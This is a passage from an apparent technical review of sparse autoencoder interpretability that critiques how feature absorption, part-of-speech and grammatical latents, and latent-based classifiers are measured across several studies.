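Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 for the parent alone. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty and keeps only the largest activations in each batch of inputs. With this limit, using one fewer latent makes room for another, which improves the reconstruction.

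### The absorption rate

To measure how often absorption happens in a real autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues start from the main latents for a letter. There may be several of these if the letter has split, as with the two cases of L. They then collect the tokens on which none of the main latents fires but the probe is correct, with a random sample of 200 if a letter has more. For each token, they estimate the effect of zeroing every latent. A token counts as absorbed if the latent whose removal most reduces the model's preference for the correct letter meets two conditions:

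- its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025;
- its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of positive tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues set both thresholds by inspecting examples and expect similar results from any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05 and any effect threshold between 0.5 and 3.0. The cosine condition is weak by itself, because about one in nine random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine above 0.025 with a given probe. It is meant to rule out unrelated latents with little computation, and almost all the evidence for absorption comes from the ablation.

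By this measure, absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, on all three models. It was more common in autoencoders that were wider or had a lower L0. Both trends fit the explanation, since a wider autoencoder has more latents for individual words and a lower L0 reflects stronger pressure to activate fewer latents. Rates varied widely by letter, with no obvious pattern by layer.

The absorption rate is probably too low, because its definition excludes two forms of absorption. If two or three latents share the missing direction, there may be none that leads the others by 1.0. If the main latent fires even slightly, the token is not counted. Experiments on artificial data suggest that this second situation is common. Recall can therefore be poor even when the absorption rate is low. Suppose the probe finds 1,000 S-words, the main latents miss 200 of them, and 60 of those meet both conditions.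 The absorption rate is 6%, but the latents have missed 20% of the words, and the rate does not explain the other 140 misses.

The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has already moved information about the first letter to the end of the prompt, so zeroing a latent at the original word has little effect on the answer. The measured absorption rate would fall towards zero even if absorption continued. Chanin and colleagues believe it does continue, but they analysed only layers 0 to 17 because they wanted causal evidence for every case.

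### SAEBench's version

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a test that would work at any layer, so SAEBench replaces the ablation with a calculation on the activations. Let $p$ be the probe's direction scaled to length 1, $h_i$ the activation of latent $i$, and $d_i$ its decoder direction. The main latents and the other latents contribute

$$M=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{main}} h_i\,(d_i\cdot p),\qquad A=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other}} h_i\,(d_i\cdot p),$$

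where the second sum includes only latents with a positive contribution. If $M$ is smaller than $x\cdot p$, the amount of the probe direction in the model's own activation vector $x$, the token receives a score of

$$\frac{A}{A+M},$$

and otherwise it receives 0. The final score is the average over all positive tokens that the probe classifies correctly. If latent 1085 supplied the whole of the probe direction on "short", the token would score 1.

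This version includes the cases that the absorption rate leaves out. Karvonen and colleagues introduced it after inspecting examples by hand and finding that in some autoencoders most cases of absorption were partial, shared among several latents, or both. However, the score no longer shows whether the model uses the absorbed direction.

The formula allows a minimum cosine for each absorbing latent and a minimum for their combined share, but the benchmark's default settings effectively turn both off, so any latent that points even slightly towards the probe can add to the score. Suppose an activation vector has 10 units along the probe direction, of which the main latent supplies 8 and twenty unrelated latents supply 0.1 each. The token scores 0.2, although the main latent fired strongly and no single latent took over from it. The original definition would not count this token as absorption.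 So a SAEBench score of 20% does not mean that the main latents missed 20% of the words, and it isn't comparable with an absorption rate of 20%.

### Autoencoders designed to reduce absorption

If absorption comes from the training objective, changing the width or L0 won't remove it, and several research teams have changed the autoencoder's design instead. The best known design is the Matryoshka autoencoder, proposed by Bart Bussmann and colleagues. It arranges the latents in nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the activation vector using only its own latents. In one version with 24,576 latents, the smallest group has 1,536 latents and the next has 4,608, including those 1,536.

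A small extension of the proof shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest group contains the parent's latent but not the child's. When both concepts are present, this group reconstructs only $(1-\delta)f_1$, which leaves a squared error of $1+\delta^2$. Absorption now has a cost, and the part of the loss that depends on it becomes

$$q(\delta^2-\lambda\delta),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. The minimum is at $\delta=\lambda/2$ instead of $\delta=1$. For the small values of $\lambda$ in the artificial data, that means almost no absorption.

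Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and Matryoshka autoencoders had the best absorption scores. Absorption got worse for every design as the width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, but only slightly for Matryoshka. They report that hierarchical designs led by 30 to 40% on their clearest tests, including absorption. But Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with the same L0 (TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations on every input).

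*Tree SAE* builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Most latents are assigned a parent and can fire only if that parent fires. If latent 6510 were the parent of latent 1085, it would have to fire on "short" whenever latent 1085 did. But the rule applies only to pairs in the tree, and a very weak activation of the parent satisfies it. In one of the paper's examples, a latent for expressions of time such as "today" and "morning" fired whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. The two concepts were unrelated, and the time latent fired only weakly on the political words.

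On OpenAI's GPT-2 small language model, Tree SAE and Matryoshka autoencoders had similar absorption rates, both lower than TopK's. Tree SAE had a lower rate than Matryoshka at a width of about 6,000 latents, but the two were about equal at 49,000. According to the paper, Tree SAE's rigid structure leaves many latents that never fire.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, question whether a concept should correspond to a single direction. Activations for the months, for instance, form a ring, which needs at least two dimensions. If only one of the concept's latents can fire at a time, each is accurate only near one part of the ring. They prove that, in that case, halving the permitted error roughly doubles the minimum number of latents. Two latents would be enough if both could fire together, but the sparsity penalty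 would still favour adding more directions.

Their autoencoder therefore switches whole groups of latents on and off together. The GPT-2 small version has 4,096 groups of six latents and activates 20 groups per token. They compared it with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders that had the same number of decoder directions and were trained on the same amount of text. Besides first letters, they tested ten families of concepts in ordinary text: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals.

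| Measure on GPT-2 small | Subspace-aware | Best conventional design |
|---|---|---|
| First letters: main latents off and another latent compensating | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Concept families: average share carried by other units | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the member, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Preserved model performance after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automated interpretability score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

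The family results extend the evidence for absorption well beyond spelling, but the comparison is somewhat biased towards the new design. For families, Dalili and Mahdavi score a group of six directions as one unit and compare it with single-direction units. A larger unit leaves less for other units to represent. When they reduced the groups from six latents to two, average family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the 46.4% of the best conventional design. For first letters, they scored individual latents in every model, and the same reduction raised average absorption only from 11.3% to 13.9%. The first-letter improvement therefore depends much less on group size. Even there, a latent in an active group isn't turned on or off individually, so it is less likely to be completely off.

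They also found that average first-letter absorption on Mistral-7B fell from 66.1% to 25.9%, and full absorption from 17.0% to 4.4%. The baseline there was an existing autoencoder, however, so differences in training may account for part of the improvement.

These studies disagree about Matryoshka autoencoders. In Dalili and Mahdavi's test of full first-letter absorption, BatchTopK was the best conventional design, so Matryoshka lacked the advantage it had in SAEBench. *Tree SAE* did find an advantage for Matryoshka on GPT-2 small, but at a different layer and over TopK, with no BatchTopK autoencoder in the comparison. Like the different patterns on Pythia-160M, this suggests that the ranking of designs on Gemma 2 2B may not hold on other models.

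### If the probe's direction is a mixture

All of these first-letter measurements treat the probe's direction as the true direction of the concept. *Tree SAE* does the same for concepts without annotations. It trains a probe to predict when a latent fires, then treats the probe's weights as the true direction of the latent's concept. But a probe can also pick up properties that tend to accompany the concept. If words that start with U are negative more often than other words (for example, "unhappy" and "unfair"), the probe for U may include some of the model's direction for negation.

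Even a small mixture can look like absorption. Suppose the letter and negation have perpendicular directions $u$ and $n$, and the probe has learned

$$p=0.96\,u+0.28\,n .$$

This probe has a cosine of 0.96 with the true letter direction, so most researchers would be satisfied with it. Now take a token for which both concepts are present with a magnitude of 1, and an autoencoder with one perfect latent for each. The letter latent contributes 0.96 along the probe and the negation latent contributes 0.28. The activation vector has a projection of 1.24, which is more than the letter latent supplies, so the SAEBench score is

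$$\frac{0.28}{0.28+0.96}\approx 0.23 .$$

The benchmark would report 23% absorption for a token on which nothing was absorbed.

The original absorption rate avoids this error because it considers only tokens on which the main latents do not fire. It also requires that removing a latent affect the letter the model names, and removing a pure negation latent should not affect it. The evidence for latent 1085 is stronger still, because "short" starts with S whatever the probe has learned, latent 6510 does not fire on it, and removing latent 1085 impairs the model's answer. The artificial data, for which the true directions are known, support the same mechanism without a probe. A mixed probe direction is therefore much more reason to doubt the exact SAEBench scores, and small differences between autoencoders, than to doubt that absorption exists.

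Latents can also be mixtures. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe one way this happens in *Feature Hedging*: an autoencoder with too few latents merges concepts that tend to occur together. The cause is the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity. Take the parent and child from the proof, but suppose there is only one latent, which fires at 1 whenever the parent is present. If its decoder direction is $f_1+\gamma f_2$, the expected squared error is

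$$r\gamma^2+q(1-\gamma)^2 ,$$

which is lowest at $\gamma=q/(q+r)$, the probability that the child is present given the parent. With the frequencies of the artificial data, $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the error falls from 0.05 to 0.04. The latent therefore does better by including some of the child's direction every time it fires, even though the child is absent in four cases out of five. Its cosine with the parent's true direction is still 0.98, so a comparison of directions would hardly reveal the mixture.

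Adding latents can reduce hedging by giving the child feature its own latent, but it also makes absorption possible. Matryoshka autoencoders face this trade-off because their smallest group of latents is itself a narrow autoencoder. If that group contains the parent's latent but not the child's, the training that discourages absorption also encourages hedging. An absorption score does not measure hedging, so a design could improve its score while its general latents became less pure.

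Hedging can also produce false agreement between a latent and a probe. If both have mixed the same correlated concept, such as negation, into "starts with U", they will have a high cosine similarity and make many of the same mistakes. The autoencoder trains on running text and the first-letter probe on a list of vocabulary, so the correlations they learn from may differ, but this isn't guaranteed. To detect the mixture, a researcher would need examples that contain only one of the two concepts, such as "uncle" and "umbrella" for the letter, and "never" and "dislike" for negation.

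## Parts of speech and other grammatical categories

A token's first letter is always the same, but a word's part of speech can depend on the sentence. "Drink" is a verb in "I drink tea" and a noun in "the drink was cold", so a program can't label it correctly from its spelling alone. Linguists provide the labels by tagging every word in a collection of real sentences, called a treebank.

*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) uses the GUM treebank, which contains 252,284 English words and punctuation marks from news, blogs, legal texts and other genres. Each has one of 17 tags, such as noun, determiner or punctuation. The tags come from Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme that covers many languages. The model is Meta's Llama-3-8B, and the autoencoder, released by the research group EleutherAI, has 131,072 latents. Most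 of the results concern layer 30, close to the model's output.

### From word pieces to tagged words

A treebank has one tag per word, but a language model may receive a word in several pieces, such as "un", "believ" and "able" for "unbelievable". Bondielli and colleagues matched words to their pieces by character position and took the latents active on the first piece of each word. They chose the first piece because the word's identity first becomes available there, and because averaging over all the pieces might dilute the signal.

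This choice has a drawback because Llama processes text from left to right. Its activation vector at "un" contains nothing about "able", the piece that marks the word as an adjective. If a latent for adjectives fires on "able" and not on "un", the study counts a miss even though the latent works correctly. The problem affects every probe in the study equally, because all of them use the same position.

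For each tag, the researchers then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the latents to distinguish words with that tag from all others. They weighted the classes so that common tags would not outweigh rare ones. In five-fold cross-validation, F1 was high for most tags and lower for rare or mixed ones, such as symbols. Together, the latents therefore contain enough information to predict parts of speech.

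To find out how many latents this takes, Bondielli and colleagues ranked the latents with positive weights for each tag, from the largest weight down. They defined the coverage of the top $k$ latents for tag $c$ as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_c(k)=\frac{\text{words tagged } c \text{ on which at least one of the top } k \text{ latents fires}}{\text{all words tagged } c}.$$

A tag's group is the smallest set of top-ranked latents whose coverage reaches 95%. The group sizes below are calculated from percentages in the paper. Recall is the share of the tag's held-out words on which at least one latent in the group fires.

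| Tag | Latents in the group | Recall on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | 4 | 0.98 |
| Punctuation | 7 | 0.95 |
| Determiner | 11 | 0.98 |
| Adposition (mostly prepositions) | 16 | 0.98 |
| Noun | 34 | 0.95 |
| Verb | 52 | 0.95 |
| Proper noun | 60 | 0.97 |
| Adverb | 72 | 0.96 |
| Adjective | 81 | 0.94 |

The 17 groups contain 498 distinct latents, 12% of which belong to more than one group. A classifier that used only these latents to choose among the tags reached an accuracy of 0.87 in cross-validation, close to the result with all the latents. When the researchers replaced half of the 498 with random latents, accuracy fell to 0.69, and with an entirely random set it fell to 0.24. Random latents are an easy baseline to beat because each is inactive on almost every word, but the comparison does confirm that the selection found latents relevant to the task.

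Bondielli and colleagues conclude that no tag corresponds to a single latent, but their method makes that conclusion hard to avoid. Suppose one latent fired on 90% of determiners and on nothing else. Its F1 would be 0.95, and most researchers would accept it as a determiner latent. Because its coverage is below the required 95%, however, the method would add more latents and report a group. The paper does not give the precision and recall of individual latents, which a $k=1$ probe would have supplied. The reported weights suggest that some tags have a leading latent. Determiners and punctuation each have one latent with a weight of about 5.5, well above the others, and the top latent for verbs is also clearly ahead, at about 2.2. Adjectives, adverbs and proper nouns have no leading latent, and their top weights are below 1.

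The groups may also be larger than necessary. The second latent in the ranking might fire on the same words as the first and add nothing to coverage, but it still counts towards the size of the group. Choosing each latent for the new words it adds could reach 95% with fewer latents.

### Why conjunctions need four latents and adjectives 81

Conjunctions, determiners and prepositions are closed classes, which rarely gain new members, while nouns, verbs and adjectives are open classes, which have thousands of members and constantly gain new ones. The closed classes mostly have smaller groups of latents. This could mean, but doesn't establish, that the model represents them more abstractly, with a few latents that each capture the category itself.

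The vocabulary offers a simpler explanation. English has few coordinating conjunctions, and "and", "but" and "or" account for nearly all occurrences. Three latents that each recognise one of these words could cover almost the whole class without any latent for "conjunction". Bondielli and colleagues also make this point and recommend reading the sizes mainly as a measure of how varied the words in each class are. Their test sentences support this reading for determiners. The share of active determiner latents varies only where the sentences alternate between "a", "an" and no determiner, and stays constant where the determiner is always "the".

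Vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation, though. Nouns have a larger vocabulary than verbs or adjectives but a smaller group of latents than either. Group sizes also change with depth, although the words stay the same. The group for adpositions shrinks from 71 latents in layer 2 to 35 in layer 15 and 16 in layer 30, while the group for nouns grows from 12 to 38 and then falls slightly to 34.

In layer 2, twelve latents cover nearly every noun. Coverage ignores false positives, so a group this small could reflect either a compact representation or latents that fire on almost everything. The study's measure of selectivity is much lower in layer 2 than in the later layers, which suggests the second explanation.

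### When any latent counts as a hit

That measure is distinctiveness. Let $M_{c,c'}$ be the share of held-out words tagged $c$ on which at least one latent in the group for tag $c'$ fires. The distinctiveness of $c$ is

$$D(c)=\frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'}M_{c,c'}} .$$

If only the noun group ever fired on nouns, the distinctiveness of nouns would be 1. If all 17 groups fired on nouns equally often, it would be 1/17, or 0.06, which the paper treats as chance. (The paper describes a value of 1 slightly differently, as meaning that the noun group fires on nothing but nouns. That would require a sum over the tags of the words instead of over the groups.)

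The average distinctiveness was 0.27 in layer 30, 0.32 in layer 15 and 0.15 in layer 2. The groups are well above chance but far from exclusive. Dividing each tag's recall by its distinctiveness gives the number of groups that fire on an average word with that tag. This number averages about 3.9 across the 17 tags in layer 30, so a word typically activates its own group and about three wrong ones.

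Much of this overlap comes from the rule that one active latent is enough. Adding a latent to a group can only raise its recall, and it can only raise the number of false positives too. Suppose that 34 latents fire independently of one another, each on 9% of nouns and 2% of other words. Every one of them is a useful clue, because it fires more than four times as often on nouns. As a group they behave as follows:

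$$\text{share of nouns: } 1-0.91^{34}\approx 0.96,\qquad \text{share of other words: } 1-0.98^{34}\approx 0.50 .$$

The group would pass the 95% threshold and also fire on half of all words that are not nouns. The selection procedure stops only when coverage is high and never checks precision, so the high recall on held-out text mainly shows that the coverage required on the training data carries over to new sentences.

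The same imbalance appears in simple sentences that Bondielli and colleagues wrote. They placed 160 nouns and 20 verbs in templates such as "There is a dog", "I see the dog" and "I walk", some with an added adjective, adverb or punctuation mark. Here each group predicted its tag whenever any of its latents fired, so one word could receive several tags. Average recall was 0.94 and average precision 0.19, which means about five groups fired on each word.

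Some of these latents respond to the first position in a text, not to grammar. When the researchers put "1." in front of "I saw the cute cat", latents that had fired on "I" fired on "1" instead. In three of the four constructions the first word is always "I", so someone who saw only those sentences could easily mistake these latents for pronoun latents.

Other errors on the treebank arise because some words, such as "after" and "since", can be either prepositions or conjunctions. A latent for the word "after" would fire on both uses. Interjections had a distinctiveness of only 0.09. Bondielli and colleagues suggest this may be because, under the annotation conventions, words as different as "like", "well" and "God" count as interjections when a speaker uses them in certain ways.

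The latents are more useful for telling parts of speech apart than a precision of 0.19 suggests. The classifier built on the same 498 latents reaches 0.87 accuracy on ordinary text. It uses the strength of each activation and can count a latent as evidence against a tag. The low precision therefore reflects the any-latent rule at least as much as the latents.

### How much of the result is word identity

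Bondielli and colleagues compared their probe on latents with probes on the model's layer 30 activation vectors and on its word embeddings. A token's embedding is the list of numbers the model looks up for it before any processing, so it is the same in every sentence. The researchers also ran Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word a random tag. Macro-F1 in the table is the unweighted average of the tags' F1 scores.

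| Input to the probe | Tags | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vector, layer 30 | Real | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Latents, layer 30 | Real | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Word embeddings | Real | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Latents, layer 30 | Random for each word | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The paper gives two different macro-F1 values for the probe on latents with real tags, 0.97 in the text and 0.78 in its table. The table's value is probably correct, because the text also gives a gap of 34 to 37 points between real and random tags. The gap is 34 points in accuracy and 36 in macro-F1 if the real-tag value is 0.78, but a value of 0.97 would make the macro-F1 gap 55 points.

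Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the control that word identity plays only a minor role. They reason that a probe relying on identity alone would do as well on the random tags as on the real ones. The tie with the embeddings is evidence against this. A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, so a probe trained on embeddings can only give each token the same tag everywhere, and it still scored 0.88. Words used in similar ways tend to have nearby embeddings, which lets one linear boundary separate most nouns from most verbs. Random tags don't follow that arrangement, so a probe would have to learn them word by word for thousands of words. A probe could therefore depend entirely on word identity and still do much worse on the random tags.

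The control rules out a probe that has only memorised an arbitrary list, but it does not show whether the latents represent how a word functions in its sentence. Several results suggest that they do so only to a limited extent. The selected latents from layer 2, where the model has had little opportunity to use context, reached the same accuracy (0.87) as those from layer 30. The verb group also fires on nouns spelled the same as verbs, such as "drink" in "the drink".

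The model's activations contain more information than the latents capture. A probe on the full activation vector has an error rate of 8%, compared with 12% for a probe on embeddings. The improvement presumably comes from context, but the probe on latents is no more accurate overall than the one on embeddings. However, according to the paper, the probe on latents had only about an eighth as many inputs as the probe on activations, which is consistent with 498 selected latents and 4,096 activation entries. Some of the loss may therefore come from selecting latents rather than from the autoencoder.

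The latents and the embeddings could be equally accurate but make different mistakes. For example, the latents could do better on words like "drink", whose tag depends on context, and worse on rare words. The paper does not report a comparison restricted to words that occur with more than one tag, which would settle this because an embedding probe must give "drink" the same tag in "the drink" and "to drink".

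### Single latents for tense, number and gender

"Noun" covers people, places, objects and ideas, so an autoencoder may well divide it among many latents. Past tense and plural number are narrower contrasts, and several studies report individual latents for them. But their tests differ from the treebank study's, and none requires a latent to fire on 95% of the cases in ordinary text.

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, built pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible. For each of 145 linguistic features, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, they collected 50 sentences that contain the feature and edited each one to remove it. "My grandmother was a nurse", for example, became "My grandmother worked as a nurse", which no longer uses "be" to link the subject to a description. They ran both versions through Llama-3.1-8B and gave every latent two scores:

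- sufficiency: among the pairs where the latent is off without the feature, the share where it is on with the feature;
- necessity: among the pairs where the latent is on with the feature, the share where it is off without it.

Minimal pairs remove the influence of topic because both sentences in a pair are about the same thing. The researchers then used GPT-4o to check the ten best latents for each feature, and three linguists agreed with the result on 279 of 290 latents. For English morphology, which covers word endings and prefixes, the chosen latents averaged 0.73 for sufficiency and 0.80 for necessity. These averages are probably somewhat too high because the researchers used the same pairs to choose the latents.

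In a further test, the best latent was one for the past tense, which fired on all 80 past-tense sentences and on none of the 80 sentences in each of four control sets, built around the endings "-er", "-ing", "-less" and "-ness". This is much closer to a one-to-one match than anything in the treebank study. But a latent for the ending "-ed" would also not fire on the control sentences. A harder control would use participles, such as "chased" in "the cat is chased by the dog", which have the ending without the past tense.

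Some of the edits also change more than the intended feature. In one pair, "He was able to stabilize the situation" becomes "He was able to stable the situation", which removes the verb ending but also makes the sentence ungrammatical. Because of this flaw in the data, a latent that responds to grammatical sentences could score well on the pair.

Jing and colleagues also changed the activations while the model wrote text, and asked GPT-4o whether the linguistic feature had become more or less prominent. They ran about 50 trials per condition. Setting a past-tense latent in layer 8 to zero reduced the past tense in 48% of trials, compared with 44% for random latents, a difference well within chance. The researchers suggest that other latents make up for the missing one. Raising the latent's activation to 10 increased the past tense in 12% of trials, compared with 4% for random latents. There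 is therefore much stronger evidence that the latent detects the past tense than that it controls it.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model uses the same latents for a grammatical concept in different languages. They trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages. Using Universal Dependencies treebanks in those languages, they trained a separate probe for each pair of concept and language, such as gender in French. Each probe's input is the sum of the activation vectors over a whole sentence. For each probe, they then kept the 32 latents they estimated had the most influence on its output.

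For the same concept in two languages, these sets of latents overlapped by up to 50%, measured as intersection over union. One latent was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. When the researchers removed every latent that was influential in at least two languages, the average performance of the probes on Llama fell to 61%, near chance. Removing only the quarter of these latents shared by the most languages lowered it to 64%, so a small set of very general latents accounts for most of the effect.

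The latents that most influence the probes are largely the same across languages. This is more informative than the drop in a probe's performance without them, which is expected. The overlap also makes it less likely that these latents only recognise particular words, because languages as different as Turkish and French share little vocabulary, and a latent that recognises one word would rarely be influential in both.

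Brinkmann and colleagues also tested whether changing a latent changes the model's translations. They chose one latent each for tense, number and gender, and set its activation to an unusual value while the model translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish (they left out gender for Turkish, which has none). They then fed the translations back into the unmodified model and checked whether the probe's prediction had changed. Changing one latent often changed the concept, for instance from a feminine pronoun to a masculine one, though for some concepts it often did not. The predictions of the probes for other concepts rarely changed. The researchers had to tune the activation for each concept and language, and some of the output was nonsense.

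The researchers picked these latents by hand for their readable activation patterns, so the success rates do not apply to a typical latent. They also noticed that some latents with a large effect on a probe had no comparable effect on what the model wrote.

### Latents that help choose between "has" and "have"

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) started from the model's behaviour and used no probe. They gave Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The girl that the teacher sees" and "The girls that the teacher sees". The next word should be "has" after the first and "have" after the second. For each latent, they estimated how much the model's preference between the two verb forms would change if the latent took its activation from the other opening. They call the latents with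 the largest effects, and the connections between them, a circuit.

They then tested the circuits on held-out pairs by fixing everything outside the circuit at its average value. About 100 units preserved most of Pythia's ability to choose the right verb form, and about 500 preserved most of Gemma's. When the circuits used neurons instead of latents, preserving half of that ability took about 1,500 units for Pythia and 50,000 for Gemma. The comparison somewhat favours the latents, because their circuits also include the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as units. Each error unit is a whole vector that can contain anything the latents missed, and removing the error units for the main activation vectors severely damaged performance.

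Marks and colleagues read the examples for every latent in two smaller circuits, one of 86 units in Pythia and one of 223 in Gemma, which preserve about a fifth of the ability. In both models, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the clause after it begins and ends, and others promote one of the two verb forms. Several latents share each role, as in the treebank study. Word identity also matters here, because units in the early layers tend to process specific words. The test sentences contain different words, so the evaluation leaves out the first third of each circuit.

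Gemma also has latents that fire on a plural noun and stay active until the end of its phrase. In "the secretaries near the cars", such a latent would be active on "near" and "the" as well as on "secretaries". It would have low precision against annotations that mark only plural nouns. But it would correctly track whether the main noun of the current phrase is plural, which is information the model needs to choose the verb. A researcher could annotate this property using a treebank that also records which words belong to which phrase, then score the latent against those annotations.

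## Sentence and document classification: 113 datasets and a test on harmful requests

A treebank has a label for every word, but many datasets have only one label per text, such as whether a message is spam. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) gathered 113 such datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. Some questions are about a name, like whether a historical figure is male, and some are about a phrase. Others require understanding a whole passage, such as whether its second half follows logically from its first.

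The researchers tested whether latents are useful for such tasks. If each latent corresponds to a meaningful concept, a classifier that uses only a few of them might learn the right pattern from poor training data, where an ordinary probe would pick up noise. They ran the texts, which had between 5 and 1,024 tokens, through Gemma 2 9B and took the activation vector at the last token in layer 20. They encoded this vector with Gemma Scope autoencoders, selected the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference in means, and fitted a k-sparse probe. The baselines were a linear probe and four other kinds of classifier, all trained on the activation vector itself. They measured AUC on held-out texts.

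### Results across the datasets

Probes on latents beat the baselines on only 2.2% of the datasets. In a more practical test, the researchers used validation data to choose the best classifier for each dataset. When they added latent probes to the candidates, they ended up choosing a latent probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average AUC fell slightly. Latents did not help on average when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did worse than a linear probe when many training labels were wrong.

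These results conflicted with *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), a preliminary report from Anthropic in which Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests related to biological weapons. Classifiers trained on latents did about as well as those trained on activations, and slightly better on the synthetic test sets. This advantage depended on max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation at the last token. The researchers also max-pooled the activation vectors for their baseline. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, this makes the baseline weak, because neither a single entry of an activation vector nor its maximum is likely to mean anything by itself.

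They repeated the comparison on 60 of their datasets. Max-pooled latents beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, a large improvement on 2.2%. They then built a baseline that could also use the whole text. If $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, this attention-pooled probe computes

$$\sum_t a_t\,(v\cdot x_t),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot x_s}} .$$

Training finds a direction $v$ that scores each token for the concept and a direction $q$ that determines how much each token counts towards the total. When both sides could choose between pooled and last-token versions, the latents' win rate fell to 8.7%. The numbers behind the three win rates are small. The rates match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, and none of them is a possible fraction of 60 or 113.

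The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) accepts that the stronger baseline explains part of the latents' apparent advantage in this experiment, but does not accept that pooling explains every difference between the published results. The studies also used different models, latents, classifiers and baselines. Anthropic's study covered one topic and used autoencoders trained on extra biology text. Activations did better than latents on its only non-synthetic test set. Gallifant and colleagues, who also reported an advantage for latents in 2025, compared pooled latents only with last-token activations.

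The 113 datasets are now part of SAEBench, where Chanin found them the most reliable of the measures he audited in 2026. On a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder with 65,000 latents, the best single latent averaged 0.763 accuracy, and five latents reached 0.800. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used 12 of the datasets to test probes that do not involve latents. It reported slightly better results on news classification than the 2025 study (0.98 against 0.965), so even the 2025 study's stronger baselines could probably be improved.

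A win rate shows which classifier to use, but it is weak evidence about whether a latent's description is accurate, because a latent can lose to a probe by a small margin even when it closely matches its description, or win when the description is wrong.

### Latents whose scores and descriptions disagree

To examine descriptions of latents, Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder with 131,000 latents. For each dataset, they fitted a separate $k=1$ probe to each of the 128 latents with the largest difference in means. GPT-4o then described the latent whose probe performed best. The table gives some of the results, with shortened descriptions.

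| Annotated concept | AUC of the best latent | GPT-4o's description |
|---|---|---|
| Historical figure is male | 0.892 | References to female individuals |
| Place is in Italy | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Sentence contains "living room" | 0.999 | Rooms in a house, particularly living rooms |
| Headline is clickbait | 0.967 | Events, activities or items in particular settings |
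| Text is short | 1.000 | Mathematical or programming notation |
| Text is by ChatGPT | 0.816 | Statistical or numerical data |

**Male historical figures.** The best latent for "is male" fires on women, and its description is correct. Selection by difference in means ignores the sign of the difference, so the $k=1$ probe can give this latent a negative weight. Scoring the latent's activation directly against "is male" would have given an AUC of 0.108. One therefore has to check the sign of a latent's weight before treating a high AUC as support for its description.

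The score also depends on which texts are in the dataset. If the latent never fires on men and fires on a share $r$ of the women, its AUC is $(1+r)/2$, so an AUC of 0.892 corresponds to firing on about 78% of the women. The latent is zero for the remaining women, as it is for the men. In ordinary text, it would also be zero on a recipe or a weather report, and "not female" would almost never mean "male". A test of the description should include texts to which neither label applies.

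**Places in Italy.** An AUC of 0.989 is very hard to explain if the latent represents the names of researchers. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that it fires on Italian concepts and that GPT-4o's description is wrong. One possible cause is that many of the latent's strongest examples were lists of authors with Italian names, and GPT-4o would then have described them as researchers' names without mentioning that they were Italian. Place names reveal this error because they have nothing to do with research.

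The annotations give stronger evidence against the old description than for a new one. A latent that responded to Italian spelling would also separate most Italian places from places elsewhere. To help determine whether the latent responds to location or spelling, one could test it on Italian places with English names, such as Florence, and places outside Italy with Italian names, such as Lugano in Switzerland.

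The clickbait latent shows how much a description can depend on the model that writes it. GPT-4o's description refers to events, activities and items in particular settings. Elsewhere in the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described this latent as responding to places, attractions and experiences, especially in travel writing. Neither description mentions headlines or suggests that the latent would reach an AUC of 0.967 on clickbait. Both are also so broad that it is hard to say what evidence would contradict them.

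A latent can also score well by detecting a common sign of the concept. One dataset labels questions by whether they are about causality, and the best latent, with an AUC of 0.947, responds to questions that begin with "Why?". Kantamneni and colleagues list it as potentially spurious. The latent probably would not detect "What made her leave?", but missing such questions would hardly lower its score if the dataset contained few of them. It would be a mistake to label the latent "questions about causality" when "questions with 'why'" describes it accurately.

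### "Living room" in French

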